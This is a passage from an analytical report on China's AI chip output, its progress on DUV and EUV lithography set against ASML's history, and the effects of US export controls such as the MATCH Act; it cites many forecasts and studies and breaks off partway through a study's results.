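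The total jumps from 1 million in 2028 because HBM wafers increase five- to sixfold and computing power per gigabyte of memory roughly triples. This tripling depends on the Ascend 980, for which Huawei has published no specifications. If the 980 needed as much memory per unit of computing power as Huawei's 2028 chips, the total would be only 4 to 6 million H100e.

At the 40% yield assumed earlier, making 12 to 18 million H100e of Ascend 950s would also take 70,000 to 105,000 advanced wafers a month for logic dies. SemiAnalysis forecasts 80,000 a month for SMIC in 2027, including wafers for phones and all other products. Huawei's own plants and a denser process would help, but logic dies might by then be as scarce as memory.

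### LogicFolding

Huawei plans to get more computing power out of each chip by stacking logic dies on top of each other, a method it calls LogicFolding. Engineers split a block of circuits between two layers and join the layers through tiny copper pads, a technique called hybrid bonding. Some signals then travel a short distance up or down instead of a long way across the die, which saves time and power without making the transistors smaller.

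Huawei has started by using folding in phone chips. It reports that folding made its 2026 phone processor 54% denser, cut power use by 41% and raised the maximum clock speed by 13%. But the chip doesn't deliver the last two gains at the same time, because, as Epoch AI points out, Huawei measured the power saving with the chip running more slowly, at a lower voltage.

AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips because they are larger. If 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone dies worked, about half of stacked pairs would have two good dies (0.7² = 0.49). At the same defect density, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work, so fewer than 2% of pairs would have two good dies. For dies the size of the Ascend 950's, about one pair in eight would. Huawei could raise these shares by testing dies first and stacking only the good ones, but it can't do this if it bonds whole wafers together.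 Stacking is also harder because an AI chip produces hundreds of watts of heat, compared with about 10 for a phone chip.

Export controls do little to hinder production of two-layer chips because they don't cover most of the bonding machines. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of these machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter.

Epoch AI expects Huawei's first folded Ascend chip in 2030. At its conference in September 2026, Huawei said that the Ascend 970 and 980, due in 2028 and 2029, would both use a new "Tao" architecture, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). That could mean folding will arrive before 2030, but Huawei uses almost the same name, Tau Scaling, for a broader approach that includes networking and software, so the "Tao" chips may not be folded.

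Folding will probably have little effect on how many chips China makes this decade. A folded, two-layer chip uses about twice as much logic silicon as a single-layer one, so Huawei would get more computing power from each gigabyte of HBM but not much more from each logic wafer. Folding would help most if HBM were still scarce and SMIC had wafers to spare.

### Why other estimates differ

Estimates of Huawei's production differ widely, even for years that are already over.

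| Estimate | Chips in 2025 | Chips in 2026 | Chips in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 from Chinese HBM | None given |
| Council on Foreign Relations, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Council on Foreign Relations, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million, of which 240,000 from Chinese HBM | None given for all memory sources |

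The first and last rows have similar estimates of Chinese HBM production in 2026, but their totals for that year differ by a factor of five because Epoch AI also includes foreign HBM and chips with cheaper memory. SemiAnalysis expected foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025 and did not include chips with cheaper memory. It expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. It also estimated that Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs that year if it had enough HBM for all its logic dies.

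The Council on Foreign Relations article did not model memory. Its author, Chris McGuire, used the high end of published estimates for 2025 as his median case, assumed growth from there, and doubled the numbers for his high case. He described 800,000 chips in 2025 as double the highest public estimate, but that figure almost exactly matches the other two estimates of Huawei's production. He also appears to have applied SemiAnalysis's figure for 2026 to 2025. Still, his conclusion about Nvidia holds up, since even his high case gives Huawei only 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

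Other Chinese designers add less to the total than their chip counts suggest. Cambricon aims to deliver 500,000 AI chips in 2026, more than three times its 2025 output, according to Bloomberg figures in Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. Only about 20% of its largest dies work. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts each Cambricon chip as about 0.26 H100e, so meeting the target would add around 130,000 H100e, or 15% of Huawei's output. Cambricon competes with Huawei for SMIC wafers and much of the same HBM, so some of its growth would reduce Huawei's output.

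ChinaTalk estimated that all the AI chips Chinese companies had designed and sold so far came to about 904,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei accounts for 78% of that total. The estimate includes dies that TSMC made, and its Huawei figures come from Epoch AI, so it isn't an independent check on the model.

### How much the answer depends on the inputs

Several of the most important inputs come from SemiAnalysis, including the figures for CXMT's HBM wafers, the world's HBM wafers (from which Epoch AI calculates Nvidia's output) and the foreign stockpile. The two models' agreement about Chinese HBM therefore does little to confirm either one. Reuters reported yields of 20% to 30% at CXMT, which gives some support to the assumed 25%, though the report concerns a newer type of HBM.

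SemiAnalysis has also raised some of its forecasts quickly. In September 2025, it expected CXMT to have capacity for 490,000 DRAM wafers a month in 2030. By June 2026, Wang and colleagues expected 500,000 by the end of 2028. According to Tom's Hardware, the plants that CXMT is building or planning could raise its capacity above 600,000.

How much of that capacity goes to HBM is largely a political decision. Wang and colleagues note that ordinary DRAM is more profitable for CXMT than HBM and yields over three times as many bits per wafer. CXMT's prospectus for its 2026 share listing included no HBM project. Wang and colleagues' forecast already assumes that the government will press CXMT to make more HBM, but the government could press harder than they assume.

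If CXMT added HBM wafers twice as fast after 2026, it would reach 170,000 a month by the end of 2028, using about a third of its capacity, instead of 100,000. Many of the extra wafers would come too late for that year's chips because of the five-month lag, so Huawei would make about 1.5 million H100e in 2028 instead of 1 million. That would still be only 1.5% of Nvidia's output.

Changing how much memory the chips use could make a bigger difference. If Huawei also used 80 gigabytes per H100e, like the H100, the same memory would be enough for about 5 million H100e. Making them would take about 29,000 advanced logic wafers a month at the yield assumed earlier, or about 58,000 at half that yield. Both are within SemiAnalysis's forecast for SMIC in 2027, although the second would leave little capacity for phone chips.

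Huawei could also keep making chips without HBM. Epoch AI saw no sign of this in Huawei's roadmap after the 950PR, but Huawei has since announced an Ascend 960PR for the third quarter of 2027, according to The Indian Express' *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*. If the 960PR also uses cheaper memory, and Huawei makes 750,000 a year, it would add about 750,000 H100e. Huawei brought the other version, the 960DT, forward to the first quarter of 2027. This matters less because the 960 is due to have twice the computing power of the full 950DT but also twice the memory, so Huawei would get no more H100e from the same amount of HBM.

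### Absolute output and the ratio to Nvidia

The ratio of China's output to Nvidia's measures how well China is competing, and it can stay low while China's output grows quickly. Huawei's million H100e in 2028 would be more than all Chinese designers had sold in total by the time of ChinaTalk's count. If the other designers got as much computing power per unit of HBM as Huawei, China's total from domestic HBM would be about 1.5 million H100e. A treaty that halved Nvidia's production would double China's ratio even if China's output stayed the same.

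The ratio does affect whether China would join a treaty. As long as American companies can train much larger models than Chinese companies can, China has a reason to want limits on both countries' companies, or access to foreign chips. The Council on Foreign Relations article argues that China's shortage will get worse because the computing power used to train leading models has grown by a factor of about 4.2 a year since 2018. On that view, China could make millions of H100e a year and still need foreign chips to train frontier models.

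A training limit depends on absolute output, though, and these models are accurate to within a factor of two at best. Even a 5% error in an estimate of one million H100e would be 50,000 H100e, so inspectors would need counts from the plants.

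## Forecasts of when China will have its own lithography machines

Chinese plants make their most advanced wafers on imported lithography machines, so how far China can expand production without foreign consent depends on when it can build comparable machines itself. Published forecasts for a Chinese EUV machine range from 2027 to 2044, but they are mostly for different events. Some are for a machine that works in a laboratory, and others are for one that a chip plant relies on every day.

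### How long ASML took

ASML has a monopoly on EUV machines and 98.7% of the market for immersion machines, so forecasters tend to compare China's progress with ASML's history. The most detailed of these forecasts is *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, which The Substrate published in June 2026. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts the development of AI, wrote it with The Substrate.

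DUV machines have used two main kinds of laser, krypton fluoride (KrF) and argon fluoride (ArF), which has a shorter wavelength. Nikon delivered the first DUV machine to chip plants for research in 1988. ASML shipped its first KrF machine in 1991, its first ArF machine in 1998 and its first immersion machine, which also used an ArF laser, in 2004. Its NXT:1950i of 2009 could reach 22 nm with two exposures per layer. The NXT:1980Di of 2015 was good enough for 7 nm chips, which TSMC began producing commercially in 2018.

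EUV took almost as long to develop. In World of Photonics' *Hitting a golf ball on the moon*, Peter Kürz of Zeiss, which makes ASML's mirrors, says his company began working on EUV in the mid-1990s. A consortium called EUV LLC began commercial development in 1997, and ASML joined in 1999. ASML shipped demonstration machines between 2006 and 2008 and a full prototype in 2010, but the light source delayed volume production. According to Tom's Hardware, the source produced about 10 watts in 2007 and only 11 watts in 2012. ASML began shipping a machine for volume production in 2017. Samsung and TSMC began using it commercially in 2019, and TSMC used it for 5 nm chips in 2020.

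ASML had little to sell during most of those years. It kept going because Intel, Samsung and TSMC invested in it. Nikon and Canon had dominated lithography before EUV, but neither produced a commercial EUV machine.

### The base-rate forecast

A base rate is a forecast based on how long similar projects took, before adjusting for what is special about the new one. The AI Futures Project calculated base rates for two milestones, the large-scale commercial use of Chinese immersion machines that can make 7 nm chips and of Chinese EUV machines that can make chips of 5 nm or below.

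It used two methods. The industry method measures how long the world's chip industry took from starting work on a technology to using it commercially, and adds that time to the year China started. The product method starts from the old ASML machine that most resembles China's best current one, and adds the time ASML took to get from that machine to the technology being forecast.

| Method and machine | Interval in the past | China's starting point | Result |
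|---|---|---|---|
| Industry, immersion DUV | 30 years, from the first DUV research machine (1988) to TSMC's 7 nm (2018) | 2002, when SMEE was founded | 2032 |
| Industry, immersion DUV | 27 years, from ASML's first KrF machine (1991) to TSMC's 7 nm (2018) | 2011, SMEE's first KrF machine | 2038 |
| Industry, EUV | 23 years, from EUV LLC (1997) to TSMC's 5 nm (2020) | 2015, the Made in China 2025 plan | 2038 |
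| Industry, EUV | The same 23 years | 2021, when Huawei took a central role | 2044 |
| Product, immersion DUV | 8 years, from ASML's machines of 2007 to the NXT:1980Di (2015) | 2025, a 28 nm machine in tests at SMIC | 2033 |
| Product, immersion DUV | 11 years, from the same machines to TSMC's 7 nm (2018) | The same machine | 2036 |
| Product, EUV | 12 years, from a 2008 demonstration machine to TSMC's 5 nm (2020) | 2025, the Shenzhen prototype | 2037 |
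| Product, EUV | 14 years, from a 2006 demonstration machine to TSMC's 5 nm (2020) | The same prototype | 2039 |

Each method gives an earliest and a latest date, and the midpoint serves as the median. For immersion DUV, both midpoints are close to 2035. For EUV, they are 2041 with the industry method and 2038 with the product method. The post recommends starting any forecast from the mid-2030s for immersion DUV and the late 2030s for EUV, and moving either date into the 2020s only for strong reasons.

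The year China's EUV effort began is the least certain input. CSIS, a Washington think tank, points out in *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* that the Chinese government named lithography a strategic technology in its 2006 long-term science plan. If the effort began then, the industry method gives 2029, which is hard to believe because China's prototype has yet to make a chip. The end date matters less. ZEISS says the first phones with EUV-made chips appeared in 2018, and using that year instead of 2020 would make the EUV dates only two years earlier.

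The product method doesn't need a starting year, but it does require judging which machines are comparable. One possible measure is the power of the light source. Langdao's source probably delivers less power than ASML's did in 2007, which would put China at or before ASML's 2007 stage. But the power of ASML's sources hardly changed over the next five years, so a Chinese source of 11 watts could match ASML's from either 2007 or 2012.

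The industry method can also be tested on the past. ASML's first immersion machine came 13 years after its first KrF machine. Adding 13 years to the date of SMEE's first KrF machine gives 2024 for China's first immersion machine, while counting from SMEE's founding gives 2018. According to the Financial Times, SMIC was testing a Chinese immersion machine by September 2025. By these measures, China has been between one and seven years slower than ASML, even though ASML had already developed the technology. For most of that period, however, the export controls were not yet in place, so Chinese plants could buy ASML's immersion machines and had little need for Chinese ones.

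### Reasons to expect a faster or slower pace

China can avoid repeating ASML's mistakes, such as trying xenon as the fuel for its light source before settling on tin. The AI Futures Project also expects China to keep gaining from espionage, since Chinese hackers have broken into ASML and related institutions several times. Chinese engineers can also take apart the immersion machines they already have.

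Former ASML employees may help China more than stolen files, because much of what they know has never been written down. People in the Shenzhen project told Reuters that the prototype would have been nearly impossible without the former employees. In a 2021 CSET survey, seven industry experts rated skilled people as the input China's equipment makers most lacked. They considered skilled people about as important as three other inputs combined: investment, blueprints and machines to inspect.

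Money is less of a constraint for China than it was for ASML, whose suppliers needed a business case before they would invest in EUV. Chinese suppliers are working towards a national goal, and the third phase of the state's main chip fund has about $48 billion to invest. China might also want more than 100 machines a year for AI chips, while ASML's first EUV customers, which mostly made phone chips, bought tens a year.

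AI could also speed up the work. AI coding tools can already help write the millions of lines of code that an EUV machine runs on, and better simulations might replace some physical experiments. The size of this effect is one of the post's largest uncertainties. The post is more sceptical about unusual light sources, such as the particle accelerator that a group linked to Tsinghua University wants to build, because producing EUV light is a small part of building a commercial machine.

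The arguments for later dates are mostly about suppliers and customers. Zeiss and Trumpf, which makes the lasers, were world leaders before they began working on EUV, while many of China's suppliers grew out of university laboratories. A shortfall in one part can hold up the whole machine. Ahn Jin-ho, the Hanyang University professor, thinks the optics are among the biggest hurdles. He adds that masks, photoresists and the thin films that protect the masks must all work with the machine.

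Chinese chipmakers have avoided Chinese lithography machines whenever they could buy ASML's. SMEE's KrF machine brought in about $50 million before the company discontinued it for lack of interest, and its 90 nm machine, first built in 2011, has hardly sold. A Chinese semiconductor executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that no chipmaker had dared to switch one on. Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* cites a supplier to the major Chinese chipmakers who said that most production lines still used ASML or Nikon machines, even if they were older models.

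This reluctance deprives toolmakers of feedback. SMIC now has more reason to help, since export controls limit what it can buy. But it is a less experienced partner than TSMC was for ASML, and its engineers may find it harder to tell whether a fault comes from the lithography machine or from another step. Low yields on its most advanced process also leave it with fewer good wafers for tests.

### What other forecasters mean by their dates

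In September 2026, analysts at the Swiss bank UBS predicted that China would produce immersion DUV machines in high volume within two to five years, between 2028 and 2031. They thought China was unlikely to develop EUV machines within the next decade (TrendForce, *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years*, 2026).

TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade* explains that the analysts compared patents on light sources and lasers and placed China about where ASML was in 2004, 15 years before EUV machines went into mass production. Taken literally, the comparison means China would reach that stage in 2041. Patents are a doubtful guide to a secret project, whose developers have good reason not to file any. The immersion forecast also doesn't specify a process node, so machines good enough only for 28 nm chips would fulfill it.

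Headlines add to the confusion. "This decade" ends in 2030, but the ten years UBS meant end in 2036. The Star's headline, *China's EUV goals not likely this decade*, has the same problem. In the article, Ahn says that China could demonstrate a single EUV machine but is unlikely to have one for high-volume manufacturing within the next decade. The article also gives China's 2028 target as mass production, whereas Reuters' sources said it was working chips from the prototype.

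Frank Rohmund, who runs Zeiss's semiconductor division, called 15 years a "reasonable assumption" for China to develop EUV machines, though he said its progress was hard to quantify. Kyriasoglou and Engle's *China 15 years behind in developing top chipmaking tools* also reports his view that export restrictions speed up innovation in China. ASML owns 24.9% of his division. Rohmund had a reason to give a distant date, which reassures investors in both companies, but also a reason to give a near one, which would have strengthened his argument against the controls.

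ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, estimated that the ban on EUV exports would leave China 10 to 15 years behind the West, according to the quotation in Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind*. He gave this often-cited estimate to the Dutch newspaper NRC in December 2024, as TrendForce notes, but he gave no date for a Chinese machine. A reader could infer a date of 2029 to 2034 by counting the lag from the first commercial use of EUV in 2019, or 2034 to 2039 by counting from the interview.

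ASML has a lot at stake in such estimates. Its shares fell by about 10% in the two days after the reports of Chinese immersion machines in July 2026, wiping more than €60 billion off its market value, according to Sterling's *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze*. The Vanguard USA reports in *ASML CFO says MATCH Act bill would backfire on China* that the company's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that limits on immersion exports might slow China but would not stop it. He gave no date for China's own machines either.

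Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. His firm sells research on the chip industry and has argued for tighter controls. As the AI Futures Project points out, ASML's EUV machines could be called pre-commercial from 2006 until 2019, so it is unclear from the prediction how close China would be to commercial use.

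Chinese forecasts tend to be earlier. Xiang Ligang, who heads a technology industry alliance in Beijing, expects Chinese lithography to become gradually more competitive between 2028 and 2030, according to the state-run Global Times' *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*.

In February 2026, a group of Chinese academics and chip executives proposed goals for the five-year plan that ends in 2030. They suggested that by then China should have completed most of a wholly domestic 7 nm production line and begun trial runs. According to a news report on the forum SemiWiki, they also wanted to combine China's separate EUV components in the same period. The executives came from firms such as Naura, an equipment maker that would benefit from spending on these goals.

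Ahn suggests that China may be publicizing its prototypes to persuade the United States and its allies to lift their restrictions (Jo, 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*). Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University adds that state-backed projects need to show results and attract more funding. Langdao's promise of three to five years refers only to mass production of the light source (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*).

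People who make predictions on forecasting websites mostly have no commercial stake in the answer. Metaculus' *When will China manufacture extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment domestically?* (2023) had 27 or 28 forecasters during 2025, and their median forecast moved between June 2027 and April 2028. A single prototype might meet the question's criterion of a "fully functional" machine.

In September 2025, Metaculus forecasters also gave an 80% chance that a plant would use a Chinese-made immersion machine in volume production before 2028. They gave a 90% chance that a Chinese plant would use EUV in volume production before 2033, but that question didn't require the machine to be Chinese-made.

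The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV ArFi photolithography machines* set the most exact milestone. Before 1 January 2026, a Chinese organization had to produce immersion machines that could process at least 140 wafers an hour. No Chinese company is publicly known to have met that standard in time. In its survey, CSET asked the much vaguer question of when China would have an internationally competitive lithography industry, which could mean one that makes almost any of the machines discussed here.

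### The forecasts sorted by milestone

The table groups the main forecasts by what would have to exist for each one to come true.

| Milestone | Forecaster | Date | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV light from a prototype | Reuters' sources | Achieved in 2025 | Unknown |
| EUV light source in mass production | Langdao | 2029–2031 | Raising money |
| Working EUV machine | Metaculus | 2027–2028 (median) | None known |
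| Pre-commercial EUV machine | Patel | By 2030 | Sells industry research |
| Working chip made with EUV | Chinese government | 2028 | Wants export controls lifted |
| Working chip made with EUV | People close to the Shenzhen project | 2030 | Unknown |
| Commercial production with EUV, any make of machine | Metaculus | Before 2033 (90%) | None known |
| Commercial EUV machines | UBS | After 2036 | Sells research to investors |
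| Commercial EUV machines | Ahn | After 2036 | None known |
| Commercial production with Chinese EUV | AI Futures Project | 2037–2044 | None known |
| Chinese EUV machines, stage unspecified | Rohmund | About 2041 | Supplies ASML |
| Immersion DUV in volume production, no node named | Metaculus | Before 2028 (80%) | None known |
| Immersion DUV machines in high volume, no node named | UBS | 2028–2031 | Sells research to investors |
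| Fully domestic DUV machines, no node named | Patel | By 2030 | Sells industry research |
| Commercial use of 7 nm-capable immersion DUV | AI Futures Project | 2032–2038 | None known |

Most of the disagreement about EUV arises because the forecasts predict different milestones. Forecasts of a working machine or chip all fall between 2027 and 2030. Forecasts of commercial use fall after 2036, except for the one that would count imported machines. Both groups could be right. ASML took ten years to get from its full prototype to 5 nm production, so if the Shenzhen machine makes working chips in 2028 or 2030 and China then matches ASML's pace, commercial production would follow in 2038 or 2040.

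However, the agreement on late dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because UBS, Ahn and the AI Futures Project all reason from ASML's history, and Rohmund's company is ASML's partner. If that history is a bad guide to China's progress, these forecasts are probably all wrong in the same direction.

For immersion DUV, UBS forecasts 2028–2031, while the base rate is centred on 2035. Much of this remaining gap arises because the two dates refer to different nodes. ASML took six years to get from the NXT:1950i to a machine capable of 7 nm. If China were selling a machine like the NXT:1950i in volume by 2028 and then took as long as ASML, it would have one capable of 7 nm by 2034.

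### How much one company's history can prove

The ranges in the base-rate forecast reflect only doubt about which dates to compare. They don't include variation in development times between companies, because only one company has succeeded with EUV. Basing the forecast on that company alone also makes the task seem easier than it was. Nikon and Canon did not succeed, even though they had more experience in lithography than any Chinese firm has now, so a forecast should leave some chance that China doesn't succeed at all in this period.

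China could also be faster, because it might avoid the five years in which the power of ASML's light source hardly rose. If it saved all five years, the product method would give 2032 to 2034 for EUV instead of 2037 to 2039. It would probably save less, because ASML and its suppliers were also improving mirrors and other parts during those years, and China would still have to do that work.

The product method also gives the speed China would need to meet a given date. To get from its 2025 prototype to commercial production by 2033, China would have to move 1.5 to 1.75 times as fast as ASML did, which a well-funded follower could plausibly manage. To get there by 2030, it would have to move 2.4 to 2.8 times as fast. That seems very unlikely, since people close to the project expect only its first working chips by then.

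ASML's history is probably a better guide for EUV than for immersion DUV. Chipmakers wanted EUV years before it worked, so the delay mostly reflects how hard the engineering was. Immersion machines improved roughly as fast as customers needed, and nobody was ready to make 7 nm chips in 2009. SMIC already has a 7 nm process and wants machines for it now. It would have to adjust that process to a new machine, but it wouldn't have to wait through several generations of chips first. This is a reason to favour the first half of the 2032–2038 range for immersion DUV. For EUV, the base rate is good evidence against commercial production before about 2032, but it doesn't help decide between 2035 and 2042.

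Even after building its first commercial machine, China would still be far from producing them in large numbers. ASML planned to be able to build 110 EUV machines a year by 2028 and is now considering about a dozen more, according to Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026).

### Whether the immersion deliveries change the forecast

The first reports that Aishengna was building immersion machines came in July 2026, a month after the base-rate forecast came out. They may be a sign that a date in the mid-2030s is too late.

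But the AI Futures Project had already allowed for something similar. It knew that SMIC was testing a machine from Yuliangsheng, whose teams Aishengna later took over, and that Yuliangsheng was aiming for mass production as early as 2027. It expected the 2027 machine to resemble ASML's NXT:1950i. If the machines delivered in 2026 are as good as the NXT:1950i and later progress follows ASML's pace, 7 nm-capable machines would be in commercial use between 2032 and 2035. If they are only as good as ASML's machines of 2007, the range becomes 2034 to 2037. The original range was 2033 to 2036, so the news moves the forecast by at most a year in either direction.

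China's record is also a reason for caution. Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* notes that SMEE reportedly introduced an immersion machine for 28 nm chips in 2023, but finds no evidence that any chipmaker adopted it for mass production. At the 20 machines a year planned for 2027, Aishengna would need more than six years to build as many immersion machines as ASML shipped in 2025 (131, according to Sterling).

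TNW goes further than UBS, concluding from its forecast that the Dutch government's licences for immersion machines will probably become ineffective within two to five years. Those licences cover ASML machines that can make 7 nm chips. Chinese machines limited to 28 nm would not replace the ASML machines, but they could free some of those in China for more advanced work.

Deliveries to plants are still better evidence than a prototype at a trade fair. The AI Futures Project recommends watching chipmakers, and would give more weight to SMIC installing many Chinese machines in its production lines than to any toolmaker's announcement. It also suggests tracking the specific policies the government adopts to carry out its plan for the years to 2030, since state pressure may decide whether plants accept inferior machines. The base rate would need substantial revision if SMIC began using Chinese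 machines for the finest layers of its 7 nm chips before about 2030, at speeds near RAND's figure of 140 wafers an hour.

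## Evidence on whether export controls prolong or shorten the concentration

Chinese chipmakers avoided Chinese lithography machines while they could buy ASML's. Export controls have limited those purchases, which may bring forward the dates in the forecasts. The controls also keep foreign machines, memory and engineers out of Chinese plants, which slows China's production of AI chips. Analysts disagree about which effect is larger, and the answer may differ for chips and machines.

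### The controls since 2019

The United States had few controls on chip technology for China before April 2018. That month, it cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, from American-designed chips in a dispute that began with ZTE's sales to Iran. The table lists the main steps since then. The entries up to 2024 mostly follow the histories given by Steinfeld, in *Chips, China and Choke Points*, and in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*.

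| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2019 | The United States puts Huawei on its Entity List, so exporters need a licence to supply it |
| July 2019 | The Dutch government, at American urging, cancels a licence to export an EUV machine to SMIC |
| August 2020 | American rules begin to cover foreign-made goods for Huawei if they contain American technology |
| December 2020 | SMIC joins the Entity List |
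| October 2022 | The United States restricts advanced chips and chipmaking machines for all of China, and bars Americans from helping advanced Chinese plants |
| 2023 | Japan and the Netherlands add controls on machines, and the United States widens its own |
| December 2024 | The United States adds HBM and about 140 more companies |
| December 2025 | The United States agrees to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers |
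| January 2026 | The Commerce Department moves to case-by-case licences for such sales |
| November 2026 | The Commerce Department restricts Chinese companies' remote use of large clusters abroad |

The American rules apply to foreign companies through the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with American technology. According to Steinfeld, Washington extended the rule in December 2024 to many chipmaking machines with any American content.

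The aim of the controls had also changed. Washington used to let China buy better equipment as the leading edge advanced, but in September 2022 the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called for "as large of a lead as possible". CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* connects this shift to the rules issued the following month.

Since then, the second Trump administration has made no substantive update to the controls on chipmaking machines, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* It loosened the controls on chip sales but later tightened those on remote access. Under its November 2026 rule, exporters need a licence to supply a data centre that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Total processing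 performance is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s.

### The MATCH Act

Congress is close to writing the machine controls into law. In April 2026, members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which would ban exports of immersion DUV machines to all of China and restrict supplies to five companies and all their subsidiaries. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* lists the five as SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and the memory maker YMTC.

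Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent rules. The Senate version allows an extension of up to 90 days (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). If diplomacy failed, the Commerce Department would have to impose American rules on the allies' machines.

Limits on servicing may matter more than limits on new sales. American toolmakers are barred from servicing machines in China's advanced plants, but ASML and Tokyo Electron are not. A ban on new sales would not stop the ASML machines already in China, but without repairs, spare parts and software updates they would gradually produce less. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that lawmakers have softened the bill's servicing rules. Foreign companies would need American permission to service restricted machines, but the bill would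 not ban the work. The pressure on existing Chinese plants would then depend on how often the administration granted permission.

On 3 December 2026 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law, but it had not done so when Eastland reported the agreement.

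The Dutch government is trying to stop the MATCH Act. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that "the Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it," according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, by amuse on X, reports that the prime minister, Rob Jetten, plans to raise the matter with President Trump at the G20 summit in mid-December. Washington may well get its way, because ASML depends on American parts and customers. But a treaty that tracked lithography machines would need ASML's records and the Dutch government's cooperation, which this dispute makes less certain.

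### How denial could defeat itself

Critics of the controls expect them to help Chinese toolmakers catch up. A Chinese chip plant that fears losing access to foreign machines orders Chinese ones, even if they are worse. The orders pay for the toolmaker's research, and its engineers learn from the faults that appear in daily use. The next machine is better, so more plants buy it, and eventually China no longer needs the machines that foreign governments can withhold.

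CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* argued that Chinese plants were designing American machines out of their production lines. American toolmakers then lose revenue that would have paid for research, while their Chinese and other foreign competitors gain it. The China Project's *U.S. semiconductor export controls might actually give China the edge* made an early version of this argument in 2023, when Chinese toolmakers had less than 2% of the world market.

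Even the fear of export controls can lead a chipmaker to start replacing American equipment. YMTC did so in 2019, when no significant American controls applied to it. More than 800 people at the company and its suppliers worked on this full time, and YMTC also formed partnerships with Chinese toolmakers.

The argument is strongest when allies act together. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) simulates a complete break in the chip trade between the United States and China. In the first year, American firms lose about $77 billion of sales, while mainland Chinese firms gain only $9 billion and South Korean, European, Taiwanese and Japanese firms gain a combined $62 billion. Long's think tank, ITIF, wants controls kept to a minimum, and the simulation covers the whole chip industry, so it is only a rough guide to trade in chipmaking machines. Still, it suggests a dilemma for the MATCH Act. If allies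 keep selling machines to China, the controls quickly fail, but if they stop, Chinese plants have to order from Chinese toolmakers.

### China's plans before the controls

The main reply is that China was already trying to end its dependence. It called for self-sufficiency in chip technology in 2006, and a 2015 roadmap set targets for chipmaking machines. According to CSIS's study of allied controls, these included making its own immersion DUV machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. Naura, a large Chinese toolmaker, received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, before the broad controls of October 2022.

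China has not obviously progressed faster than those plans called for. Plants were still testing Chinese immersion machines in 2026, and the Shenzhen EUV prototype is not known to have made a chip. A 2024 Bernstein analysis cited by CSIS found that China would probably beat its targets for chip design and manufacturing but might miss those for machines and materials.

This comparison is inconclusive because the targets may have been unrealistic. The 2015 roadmap also called for Chinese companies to supply half of China's 90 nm lithography machines before 2020, but SMEE's 90 nm machine hardly sold. Most of the visible progress in lithography came after foreign machines became harder to buy. That timing fits the critics' argument, although government funding was also growing over the same period.

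Even without export controls, China might not have stayed dependent on foreign chipmaking equipment. The United States put no export controls on equipment for making silicon solar cells, and China now dominates production of both the cells and the equipment. Tesla trained Chinese suppliers who now also supply its competitors. CSIS reports that foreign toolmakers similarly trained engineers at Chinese chip plants, and sometimes did contract research on advanced processes for those plants. Until October 2022, Chinese toolmakers could also generally buy critical American parts and expert advice. The export controls on chipmaking equipment took away much of this help.

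Export controls have most clearly hurt China in chip production. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, SMIC has struggled to get beyond 7 nm because it lost access to advanced machines. Even SMIC's newest process is less dense than the one TSMC introduced in 2020, so SMIC is more than five years behind by this measure. HBM controls may have had a larger effect on output, since Huawei runs short of memory before it runs short of logic dies.

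### What the studies can identify

Subsidies, export controls and demand for chips all grew after 2018, so a rise in Chinese research or sales could have come from any of them. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids part of this problem by studying an older rule. In 2006 the United States proposed restricting 77 categories of goods that China's military might use. After a review, it dropped 18 and controlled the other 59 from 2007.

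The study compared Chinese firms that had imported the controlled goods with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. It measured how much each group changed after 2007 and attributed the difference to the rule, a method called difference-in-differences. The estimates for firms that had imported controlled goods were:

- The value of controlled goods they imported fell by 89.5% from the United States and by 55.4% from all countries together.
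- Their spending on research and development rose by 49.1%.
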